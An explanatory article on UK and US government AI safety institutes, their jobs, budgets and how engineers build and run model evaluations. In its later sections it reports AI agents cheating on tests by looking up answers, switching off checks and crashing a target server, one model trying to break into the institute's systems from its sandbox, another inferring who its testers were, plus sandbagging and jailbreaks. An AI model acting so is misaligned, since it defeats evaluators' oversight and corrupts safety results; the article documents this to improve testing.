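# Machine-learning engineers in government AI safety institutes: how their tests inform policy

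## What are government AI safety bodies?

A government AI safety body is a public organisation that employs or commissions technical staff to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its engineers and scientists test the most capable AI systems, often before the public can use them, and report to ministers, other agencies and the companies that build the systems. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. The European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024.

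The best-documented government AI safety bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency. Both have changed their names, CAISSI twice, so documents only a year apart can use different initials for the same organisation.

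### The basic vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualifies one year is unremarkable the next. Only a few companies build such models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come up most often in the history of the institutes. On its own, a model takes in text or images and produces an answer. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and takes many steps towards a goal. Testers treat agents separately because an agent can do damage without a person acting on its answer.

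An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, gave an example in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). His colleagues wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they would not type classified information into a company's computers, so they asked about a harmless virus. Irving reasoned that if the model could design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for the harmless virus, it could do the same for a dangerous one.

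Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For instance, a developer may train the model to refuse, or run a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The usual attack on safeguards is a "jailbreak", a way of getting the model to do what its makers tried to prevent. When the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude, they found that jailbreaks could routinely get round its safeguards. They also found it better than any other model they had tried at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. Governments usually want both kinds of test, because tests of abilities show how much a model could help a criminal, and attacks on safeguards show how hard the criminal would have to work to get that help.

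Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release, while the developer can still change it, and depends on the developer granting access. Governments don't need permission to test an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters, but by then everyone else has access too. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release on 16 June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025.

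These tests do not certify that a model is safe. They can find a danger, but finding none proves much less. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was too weak to rule out all risks with confidence, and that some of the necessary experiments could happen only at the companies.

### Why governments wanted their own engineers

In early 2023, the companies that built frontier models held nearly all the knowledge of what those models could do. OpenAI let a small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, probe GPT-4 before its release that March, but the group came by invitation. A ministry that wanted to know what a new model could do still had to rely on what the developer told it. TIME slightly overstates the companies' control when it says that, until the British institute began work, safety testing of this kind was possible only within firms that had a commercial reason to press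 ahead whatever the tests found.

Britain began building an alternative in April 2023, when the government formed a taskforce of officials modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. He asked them why they had signed a declaration that put the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to a summit that November. He also got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their latest models before release. TIME reported that no other country had such an agreement.

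In June, Sunak announced that the companies had agreed to give "early or priority access" to their models, and a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what that meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a neural network and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask. It soon turned out that the testers could do their planned work through an ordinary chat interface, so the government dropped the request. Officials privately conceded that the request had been a mistake.

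A second worry, which took longer to resolve, was that if the tests ran on the companies' own computers, employees might watch them and adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. The two sides compromised: the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would keep classified material out of their questions. TIME treats the negotiation as an early sign that the companies held the power, which seems right, since the officials would have had nothing to test without the companies' goodwill.

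Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argued to TIME that decisions about AI should be made by a body that represents the public, and that only governments qualify. Officials added that a state is unlikely to influence what happens to AI systems if it can't examine them for itself. The institute makes the same case in explaining its origins, saying that responsible action "requires technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". One objection is that an institute with no power to compel anyone can end up as a taxpayer-funded helper to very rich companies, which remain free to release what they like. An institute can serve both the public and these companies, and which role describes it better depends on what companies and ministers do with its results.

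### How the two institutes got their present names

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with £100 million of public money. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials but signalling more interest in crime and national security.

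The American counterpart began at the same time, under President Biden, and was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

The third name follows from the president's decision to rename artificial intelligence. At the end of September 2026, Trump said he would officially call it "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September, already uses the centre's new name. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had adopted the term by November, though some experts call it more aspirational than accurate. NIST's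 pages now use "SI" in place of "AI" with the same meaning, so the new name does not imply that the centre now tests a different kind of machine.

### Powers, staff and money

UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators and cannot order a company to submit a model, delay a release or fix a fault. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards. The AI institutes also run safety tests, but they need developers to give them access to the models, and they do not prescribe standards.

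In the United States, developers' cooperation is explicitly voluntary. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also evaluates foreign systems for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour. Unlike a typical regulator, CAISI is also meant to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An executive order of June 2026 kept cooperation voluntary. It encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before public release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

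Britain relies on similar agreements. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Such a law could have made the agreements binding, but none had appeared in Parliament by January 2025. Irving told TIME that an institute in a purely voluntary system can hardly avoid wanting to stay on good terms with the companies.

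The EU AI Office is a different sort of body because it supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines under the Act.

| Body | Parent organisation | Legal powers over companies | Technical headcount | Budget | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; access by agreement | More than 100 | £66m a year; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | Own staff, with grants to outside researchers |
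| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements | Six small teams, total not stated | About $10m a year; $28m requested for fiscal 2027 | Own staff, with some outside partners |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Regulator: information requests, evaluations, fines | More than 125 staff of all kinds (2025) | Part of the Commission's budget | Own staff or outside experts whom the Commission appoints |
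| Japan AISI | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | – | – | Mainly writes testing guides and tools |
| Singapore AISI | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None | – | S$50m for the centre (2022) | University researchers |
| South Korea AISI | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None; the science ministry enforces AI law | About 30 planned (2024) | – | Own staff |
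| Canada CAISI | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | – | C$50m over five years (2024) | Largely commissions research, with some work at the National Research Council |

A dash means there is no confirmed figure, and the dated figures may have changed. Canada's institute has the same initials as the American one. Other countries have looser arrangements. France's institute, founded in 2025, coordinates existing agencies and laboratories.

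The column on testing leaves out a good deal of overlap. UK AISI tests models itself and can also give outside researchers more than £15 million in grants. CAISSI's teams build and run their own evaluations, but FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test, DualChem, that the company Scale AI published in October. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of using a model in chemistry.

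The British and American institutes differ more in funding than in law. The UK's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year and has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget plan, allotted the institute £240 million. That is £60 million to £80 million a year over the three or four years the plan covers, which is consistent with the institute's own figure. The plan also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, a separate project unrelated to testing.

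Four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It did not say how the money would be divided or how long it would last. If the money runs over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent. It is part of a package that Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts at more than £700 million, with separate sums for a biosecurity programme, cyber defence and a new £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their intended controls.

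CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives the same figure, drawn from $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives a baseline of $11 million and a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. The administration requested that increase while proposing to cut NIST's total laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million for CAISI in mid-2026 but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, FedScoop reported.

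## What jobs do their technical staff do?

UK AISI hires four main kinds of technical staff: research scientists, research engineers, software engineers and subject experts such as virologists. CAISI employs people with much the same skills, but in at least one of its teams a single job covers most of the work that UK AISI divides among several. The best public evidence on these roles is the institutes' job notices, which describe what the employer wants and may not match the work staff do.

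### Scientists and engineers

The AI Security Institute's job notice *Research Scientist, AISI* describes how technical staff divide the work. Research scientists develop the questions, hypotheses and methods, research engineers build prototypes, and software engineers keep the underlying infrastructure reliable. Applicants for the scientist's job need evidence of good research, such as peer-reviewed papers or technical reports, and must have designed and carried out original projects. The scientists also publish their results, present them to government and industry, and mentor junior researchers.

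According to the institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* notice, a research engineer maintains the code that tests large models, helps scientists turn questions into workable experiments, and documents the work well enough for someone else to repeat it. The institute wants people who have maintained complex software and run machine-learning experiments at scale. Published research is welcome but not essential.

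In practice the two jobs overlap a lot. Both require experience designing experiments and the ability to explain technical work to non-technical people, and both are on the same pay scale. In June 2026 the institute advertised a single post in its Model Transparency team under both titles, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, and by October it was doing the same for a team that red-teams AI systems for alignment, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend. The overlap makes sense because whoever writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices that can change the result, and a scientist who can't read the code can't check those choices.

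Some research engineers need hardly any background in building AI models. According to the institute's June 2026 *Research Engineer* notice for its Societal Impacts team, applicants need strong Python programming, experience in any one of data engineering, machine-learning engineering or web development, and enough knowledge of machine learning to follow recent papers. A web developer would be useful for one of the sample projects, a study in which several people and several AI systems talk to each other and play a game.

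Software engineers work less directly on the research. The Core Technology team builds most of the shared tools and maintains Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations. Typical tasks in the institute's *Software Engineer* notice include getting a new type of open-weight model running on the institute's machines and building a sealed environment in which a model can write and run code without doing harm. During a test of a new model, an engineer might also have to find out why a change to the model developer's software has broken Inspect. The institute selects software engineers mainly for the quality and speed of their programming, and treats machine-learning experience as a bonus.

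By May 2026 the chemistry and biology team had decided to build its own engineering group. AI Security Institute (2026) advertised for a senior software engineer to join the group and turn researchers' varied needs into shared systems that would last beyond one project. Engineers who work alongside biologists should understand what the biologists need, but two engineering groups can easily build the same thing twice. The institute seems aware of this problem, since the listed duties include avoiding duplication with Core Technology.

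The institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* notice of July 2026 describes an engineer who protects the institute's own systems, models and data, though the title might suggest someone who studies whether AI can hack computers. The engineer works out how an attacker might get into a new testing system, and builds safe settings into the shared software so that researchers get them without extra effort. The institute does not require a career in security, and would rather have a good software engineer who wants to learn it.

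### Virologists and hackers

The institute also needs subject experts, because a model can produce laboratory advice that looks sound to an engineer but would fail in practice. Its *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* notice, which closed in September 2026, requires a PhD in virology or a related field, or equivalent experience. The virologist helps to design evaluations and write the marking schemes, and judges which of a model's answers are scientifically meaningful and which only sound plausible. Applicants need not be machine-learning researchers, but they must understand the models well enough to argue with those who are. Hands-on experience in a virology laboratory is desirable but not required.

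Security specialists play a similar role in work on hacking. The institute's *Cyber Security researcher* notice lists skills such as finding and patching software flaws, collecting "bug bounties" (rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws), and using standard tools such as Wireshark, which records network traffic. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team (CAST), which they would join, builds simulated networks for models to attack and tests new models before release. According to the institute's *Expression of Interest* notice for CAST, the team also investigates odd behaviour, such as models that cheat in evaluations. Those investigations need both security experts, who can recognise a shortcut through a network, and engineers, who can tell whether the shortcut was a real discovery or a mistake in the test.

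The technical lead of such a team decides which abilities matter and how the results fit the institute's picture of the risk, according to the institute's *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems* notice. The lead must also give a clear judgement on how far a finding should change that picture or a policy. The chemistry and biology lead co-leads about 20 people and must make sure their research answers questions policymakers actually have, according to the *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio* notice.

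### How the institutes divide their teams

UK AISI groups much of its research by whether a team works on risks or solutions. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute job board listed CAST and Chem-Bio under "Risks", and Alignment and the Red Team under "Solutions". Core Technology and Human Influence were in neither group. Model Transparency is also a solutions team, according to the institute's *Head of Delivery* notice. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* adds two lines of work that support all the risk teams. One improves the science of evaluation, and the other tries to make sure models perform as well as they can when tested.

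CAISI has six teams, which all report up to the director of NIST. The table roughly matches them with their nearest British counterparts.

| Subject | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CAST | Cyber |
| Chemistry and biology | Chem-Bio | Chem/Bio |
| Attacks on AI systems and their safeguards | Red Team | Agent Security |
| AI that acts without human control | CAST, with Alignment working on remedies | No separate team |
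| Effects on people's beliefs and wellbeing | Human Influence, Societal Impacts | No separate team |
| Performance in real workplaces | No separate team | Applied Systems |
| Overall abilities of American and foreign models | Spread across the risk teams | Frontier Assessment |
| Shared testing software | Core Technology | Frontier Assessment builds its own |
| Dealings with AI companies | Testing team | Partnerships |

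The two institutes' work overlaps most on hacking and biology, where both want to know how much a model would help an attacker. Their other interests differ. CAISSI's Applied Systems team measures, among other things, how much AI raises people's productivity, and checks whether existing tests measure what they should. Its Frontier Assessment team compares American models with foreign ones, including what they cost to run. NIST lists no CAISSI team for alignment or for the ways AI might manipulate people. CAISSI's Partnerships team also has duties that reflect its parent agency. It writes guidelines for companies and government departments, and works with the rest of NIST on voluntary standards.

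### What delivery and policy staff add

A test needs contracts, legal advice, computing time and a deadline everyone can meet. UK AISI gives this work to "Strategy and Delivery" staff, which the institute's *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* notice calls "a profession unique to AISI". The role combines project management with policy work. In CAST, an adviser tracks the contractors who build test tasks, deals with the commercial, finance and legal teams, and checks that each project still serves the team's aims. Even Core Technology, whose staff are mostly programmers, has advertised for a *Strategy and Delivery Advisor* to help its engineers finish on time.

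The Testing team runs the most visible projects, which are tests of new models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its delivery lead coordinates work between the company and the institute's researchers and makes sure that senior officials and ministers approve the report. According to the institute's *AI Model Evaluations* notice, the lead needs no previous experience of AI but must learn technical subjects quickly and cope with short, sometimes unclear deadlines.

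Chem-Bio also has a technical programme manager, who works more closely with the science. The institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* notice of July 2026 describes someone who can turn a remark like "we should probably look into X" into a research plan with milestones and priorities. The manager also works with other parts of government on the research itself, such as by arranging to share data with the defence ministry's laboratory. "Exploitation colleagues", the staff who put the findings to use, communicate the results.

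A strategy team advises ministers on issues that span the institute's work. It had nine members when it advertised for a new lead. In its *Strategy Lead* notice, the institute sought "a seasoned Whitehall operator", meaning someone who knows how British government departments make decisions. The lead explains AI risks to ministers and removes legal obstacles to the institute's research. Recent examples of such legal work include reform of the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, and of the rules on testing models for explicit material. Candidates prepare a ministerial briefing of up to two pages on an AI issue. They may use AI if they explain at interview which model they used and how they prompted it.

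The directors, who oversee all these teams, also communicate directly with the top of government. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) wrote to the prime minister at the end of November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

### One American job and one British job

The CAISI notice for a "Member of Technical Staff" in Frontier Assessment, which predates the centre's latest change of name, puts much of this into one post. It has five main duties:

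- run evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, and develop new ones;
- analyse the state of AI, by tracking progress and carrying out machine-learning experiments;
- work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- build and maintain the software that the experiments need;
- explain AI and the team's findings to government officials.

The British institute would divide these duties among a research scientist, a research engineer, a software engineer and someone in strategy or delivery. CAISI's skill requirements are similarly broad. At the lower of its two grades, applicants need a year of specialised experience that includes AI research or building software systems. At the higher grade, they must have designed research methods or systems and led teams. A degree doesn't count towards either grade. Applicants at both grades must also show skill in speaking and in "customer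 service", a standard federal requirement for computing jobs. CAISI's definition of customers includes other agencies, so it covers an official who wants to know about a Chinese model.

A British research engineer also has some contact with policy. Two of the eight duties in the UK notice are to contribute to reports and the wider communication of results, and to work with delivery and policy colleagues so that the research feeds into government's work on AI. The British engineer helps other people explain the findings to officials, whereas the American notice makes the technical employee responsible for explaining them.

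The American arrangement lets officials put follow-up questions to the person who ran the test, who knows which results were shaky and can answer immediately. But writing memos takes time away from testing, and people who are good at running experiments on hundreds of processors do not always write well for busy readers. British officials get advice from specialists in giving advice, but findings pass through more people first, and a caveat can be lost at each rewrite. The difference may be due more to money than to principle, since CAISI's much smaller budget leaves less room for separate staff to explain results.

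Some British technical staff also speak to decision-makers. The virologist's duties include writing briefings and recommendations for senior people in government, and the head of CAST must say what a result means for policy. The more senior or specialised technical staff therefore do much of the explaining, and the strategy team brings their explanations together. Engineers mostly have little contact with decision-makers.

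### From a question to a briefing: an illustration

This project is invented, but each person in it does work that real job notices describe. An official is preparing advice on whether companies that sell synthetic DNA should check their customers more carefully. The official asks UK AISI whether a newly released open-weight biology model makes the problem worse. Ministers will discuss the matter in seven weeks.

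1. The strategy lead talks to the official and finds that the advice turns on beginners, because the current checks already catch most people with a suspicious professional record. The question becomes whether the model would help someone with little training.
2. The technical programme manager works out with the researchers what they can establish in five weeks. The Chem-Bio workstream lead agrees to put off another project to make room.
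3. The virologist picks the stages of laboratory work where beginners usually fail, and marks the topics that are too sensitive to handle outside a classified system. A research scientist designs the study around them.
4. A Core Technology software engineer gets the model running on the institute's machines, and a research engineer writes the code for the experiment. A security engineer checks who can reach the results. Meanwhile a delivery adviser hires three outside biologists and gets the contract past the lawyers.
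5. The research engineer runs the study and notices that many answers stop halfway through a sentence. The fault lies in the hosting software, not the model. The software engineer fixes it, and they lose four days running everything again.
6. The virologist and the outside biologists read the answers. Several that impressed the engineers would not work in a laboratory. The research scientist calculates how confident the team can be in the overall result.
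7. The workstream lead settles the conclusion with the team: the model helps beginners to plan, but gives them little help with practical work. The virologist writes a technical report of 20 pages.
8. The strategy lead cuts it to two pages and writes that the model "poses little risk from beginners". The research scientist objects, because the study covered only one family of viruses. They agree on a narrower sentence, and the briefing goes to the official with three days to spare.

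At CAISSI, one member of Frontier Assessment might set up the model, write the code, run the study and brief the official, while colleagues from Chem/Bio supply the biology. That person would be unlikely to write the careless sentence in step 8, but there might be nobody to have the conversation in step 1. Without that conversation, the team could have spent five weeks finding out how much the model helps experts.

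## How do engineers turn a question about risk into a measurement?

Officials usually ask about a risk in general terms, such as whether AI will let criminals break into company networks. Engineers have to narrow that question to a task that a model either completes or fails. Then they build a test around the task, run it enough times to trust the score, and check that the model got the score by doing the task rather than by exploiting a flaw in the test. Hacking is a convenient example of this process because an attack on a network either works or doesn't.

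### From a worry to a task

Engineers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they want, what skills and money they have, and what stands in their way. "Criminals using AI" could mean a beginner who gives an agent a target and leaves it to work alone, or an experienced gang that wants to work faster. These cases need different tests, because the same model could look harmless in one and alarming in the other. To study the beginner, engineers should give the agent a goal and no further help. For the gang, they would have to recruit skilled people, give half of them the model, and measure how many hours it saves.

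Engineers can't test an AI agent by letting it attack a real company, so they design tasks that stand in for the threat. They have traditionally used "capture-the-flag" challenges from hacking competitions, in which the competitor breaks into deliberately weak software to retrieve a secret string of characters, the flag. These challenges are cheap, and a computer can mark them. But Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems, and give little idea of how a model would cope with defenders who monitor their networks.

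UK AISI explains that it also tests models on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker must complete a chain of steps to reach the goal. A range is closer to the real threat than a puzzle is, but it can take months to build. The institute has only a few ranges, and each tests a model against one particular network.

Engineers also need a scale of difficulty, and they often use human working time. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured at 80 per cent reliability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI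 model to clear all cyberattack* reports that two models released that spring beat even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

### The sealed room and the harness

Engineers run agents in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, but sandboxes leak more information than one might expect. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in one of its sandboxes, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the research, despite the engineers' precautions. This is partly a security problem, but it also affects the measurement, since a model might behave differently if it can tell who is testing it.

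A worse case came during a task that the engineers had made unsolvable by mistake. One model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The attempt set off an alarm, and the institute said it might have worked against weaker security. Cutting off the internet would prevent much of this, but many programming tasks need it to download ordinary software, so engineers have to choose between a safe sandbox and one that gives the agent the tools a real user would have.

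The evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. UK AISI's harness is Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in April 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- The dataset is the list of tasks. Each entry has an input, such as the instructions for a capture-the-flag challenge, and usually a target, such as the correct flag.
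- The solver is the procedure for getting from the input to an answer. The simplest solver sends the model a question and takes its first reply. A solver for an agent works in a loop: the model proposes a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model proposes another. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text.
- The scorer compares the answer with the target. It might look for an exact match, or ask a second model to mark a long answer against written criteria.

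Keeping the dataset, solver and scorer separate lets engineers change one while keeping the others the same. If they run ten models with all three unchanged, differences in the results should come from the models. If they change only the solver, they learn how much the tools matter. The separation also saves work, since a biologist can write a new dataset without changing the code that runs the agent.

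### How hard should the testers try?

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't get its best work. Engineers therefore try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. For example, they rewrite the instructions, fix a tool the model keeps misusing, or let the model try for longer.

Test results can depend heavily on the budget for each attempt, which engineers measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models solved more hacking tasks when they had bigger token budgets. AISI later found that raising the limit also changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A small budget can hide progress because it cuts off the models that make good use of long runs.

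Long runs are inexpensive by government standards. A run of 100 million tokens on one of the British ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute's time-horizon estimates used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth as much. A model could do badly under that limit and still complete a range with more tokens, so officials need to know the token limit for each result before they compare two of them.

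Testers could always try another prompt during elicitation, but they can use the threat model to set a sensible minimum budget. If a criminal could easily spend $100 on an attack, a test that stops at $5 will understate the danger. Even a test with a generous budget shows only what the model did on that occasion, so evaluators often describe the score as a lower bound.

A model that refuses to help with hacking will fail a hacking test whether or not it has the ability, so engineers often test abilities with the safeguards off. Officials can then learn what the model could do if someone got past its protections, but little about the product that ordinary customers use. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published an exercise that tested ten ways of catching it.

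### Why someone has to read the transcripts

Once the runs finish, the harness produces a table of scores and a transcript of everything each agent did. Engineers need to read the transcripts as well as the table, because the scorer checks only what its author specified, and the author can easily leave a loophole. NIST notes that agents are especially likely to find such loopholes because they can write and run code.

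Hamin and Edelman, researchers at the American centre, looked for loopholes in the centre's past tests. In a post from late 2025, they defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. They sorted the cases into "solution contamination", where the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

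| Test | What the agent had to do | How some agents cheated | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve capture-the-flag challenges | Found flags or worked answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in old software | Looked up the later, corrected code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in old software | Switched off the checks that exposed the fault | 0.2% |
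| CVE-Bench, private version | Exploit a known flaw in a server | Crashed the server by another method | 4.8% |

These gaps are ordinary. Most of the Cybench challenges come from past competitions, and many competitors had published their solutions. According to CAISI, OpenAI's GPT-5 found and used these solutions three times, and the older o3 did so once. The centre had left internet access on in its SWE-bench runs so that agents could install the software they needed, and o3 used it to look up the original programmers' fix. In another case, the testers had accidentally left a flag in a settings file, and agents found it.

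The CVE-Bench task was meant to show whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, and an agent that overwhelmed the server with data gave no evidence of that skill. Real hackers do crash servers, and a crash is a real problem for the server's owner, but it isn't what the task was meant to test. Real hackers also look things up, but a company's network does not come with a published solution.

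Cheating in 0.3 per cent of runs would hardly change a model's score, but a rate of 4.8 per cent could reverse the order of two models only a few points apart, particularly because the successful cheating was concentrated in a few of the 15 CVE-Bench tasks. These figures are minimums, because the centre found the cases with an AI tool that searches transcripts and may have missed some. People then checked each successful case. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench data tried to guess at least one flag from clues in the instructions, and none guessed right.

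If 0.3 per cent of runs involve cheating, a person who reads 100 transcripts at random has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cases. CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to search all of them. The centre also advises testers to state the rules clearly in the instructions and to agree with other testers on what an agent may use, because otherwise one laboratory could count as cheating what another accepts as ordinary research.

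Transcripts also reveal problems that can make a capable model look weak, such as refusals and faulty tools. A team at AISI, the British institute, found both when it examined 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. By July 2026 the institute had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the original transcript.

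### How much can ten runs show?

An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt at the same task, so engineers run each task several times. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the British institute's ranges in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to put the model's success rate at precisely 60 per cent.

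For k successes in n runs, the observed success rate is

p = k/n

and its standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary if the engineers repeated the whole experiment, is

√(p(1−p)/n).

With 6 successes in 10 runs, the estimated success rate p is 0.6 and the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 0.155. The usual shortcut for a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p, which here gives about 30 to 90 per cent. The shortcut works badly with few runs, and it fails completely when a model always succeeds or always fails, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width, even after only two or three runs.

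The Wilson interval avoids this problem by including every true rate with which the observed result would be reasonably compatible. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 31 to 83 per cent. If it succeeds in 60 of 100, the interval is about 50 to 69 per cent. The observed rate is the same, but the first result is compatible with a model that usually fails, while the second is barely compatible with one. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs make it only about three times smaller.

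Small numbers of runs make models hard to compare. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 3 of 10 runs and the newer version in 6 of 10, apparently doubling the success rate. But if the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version may well be better, but those 20 runs are poor evidence for it.

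A model that fails a dangerous task in every test may still be able to do it occasionally. Suppose it fails 30 times out of 30. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the same result would occur about one time in five. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10 per cent for 30 runs. At that rate, a criminal who tried a hundred times could expect about ten successes.

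Repeating the same tasks can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks ten times each, always solving six of them and never solving the other four. The engineers have 60 successes in 100 runs, for which the formula gives an interval of 50 to 69 per cent. That is too narrow if they want to know how the model would do on new tasks of the same sort, because the repeats added no information about that. The right count is six successes in ten tasks, which gives an interval of 31 to 83 per cent.

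Most cases fall in between. With m runs of each task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, a total of n runs is worth roughly n/(1 + (m−1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5 in the example, the 100 runs are worth about 18. Repeated runs still help establish how reliably a model solves a given task, but they don't measure how well it would do on others.

AISI has published software for both problems. HiBayES is a set of statistical methods that account for how runs are grouped into tasks, and tasks into wider subjects. A newer tool, optstop, allocates computing resources by continuing to run tasks whose results are still uncertain and stopping when an estimate is precise or stable enough.

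### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The best-known British range is The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The network is weakly defended, and its builders planted a route for the attacker to find. No model had completed the attack before April 2026.

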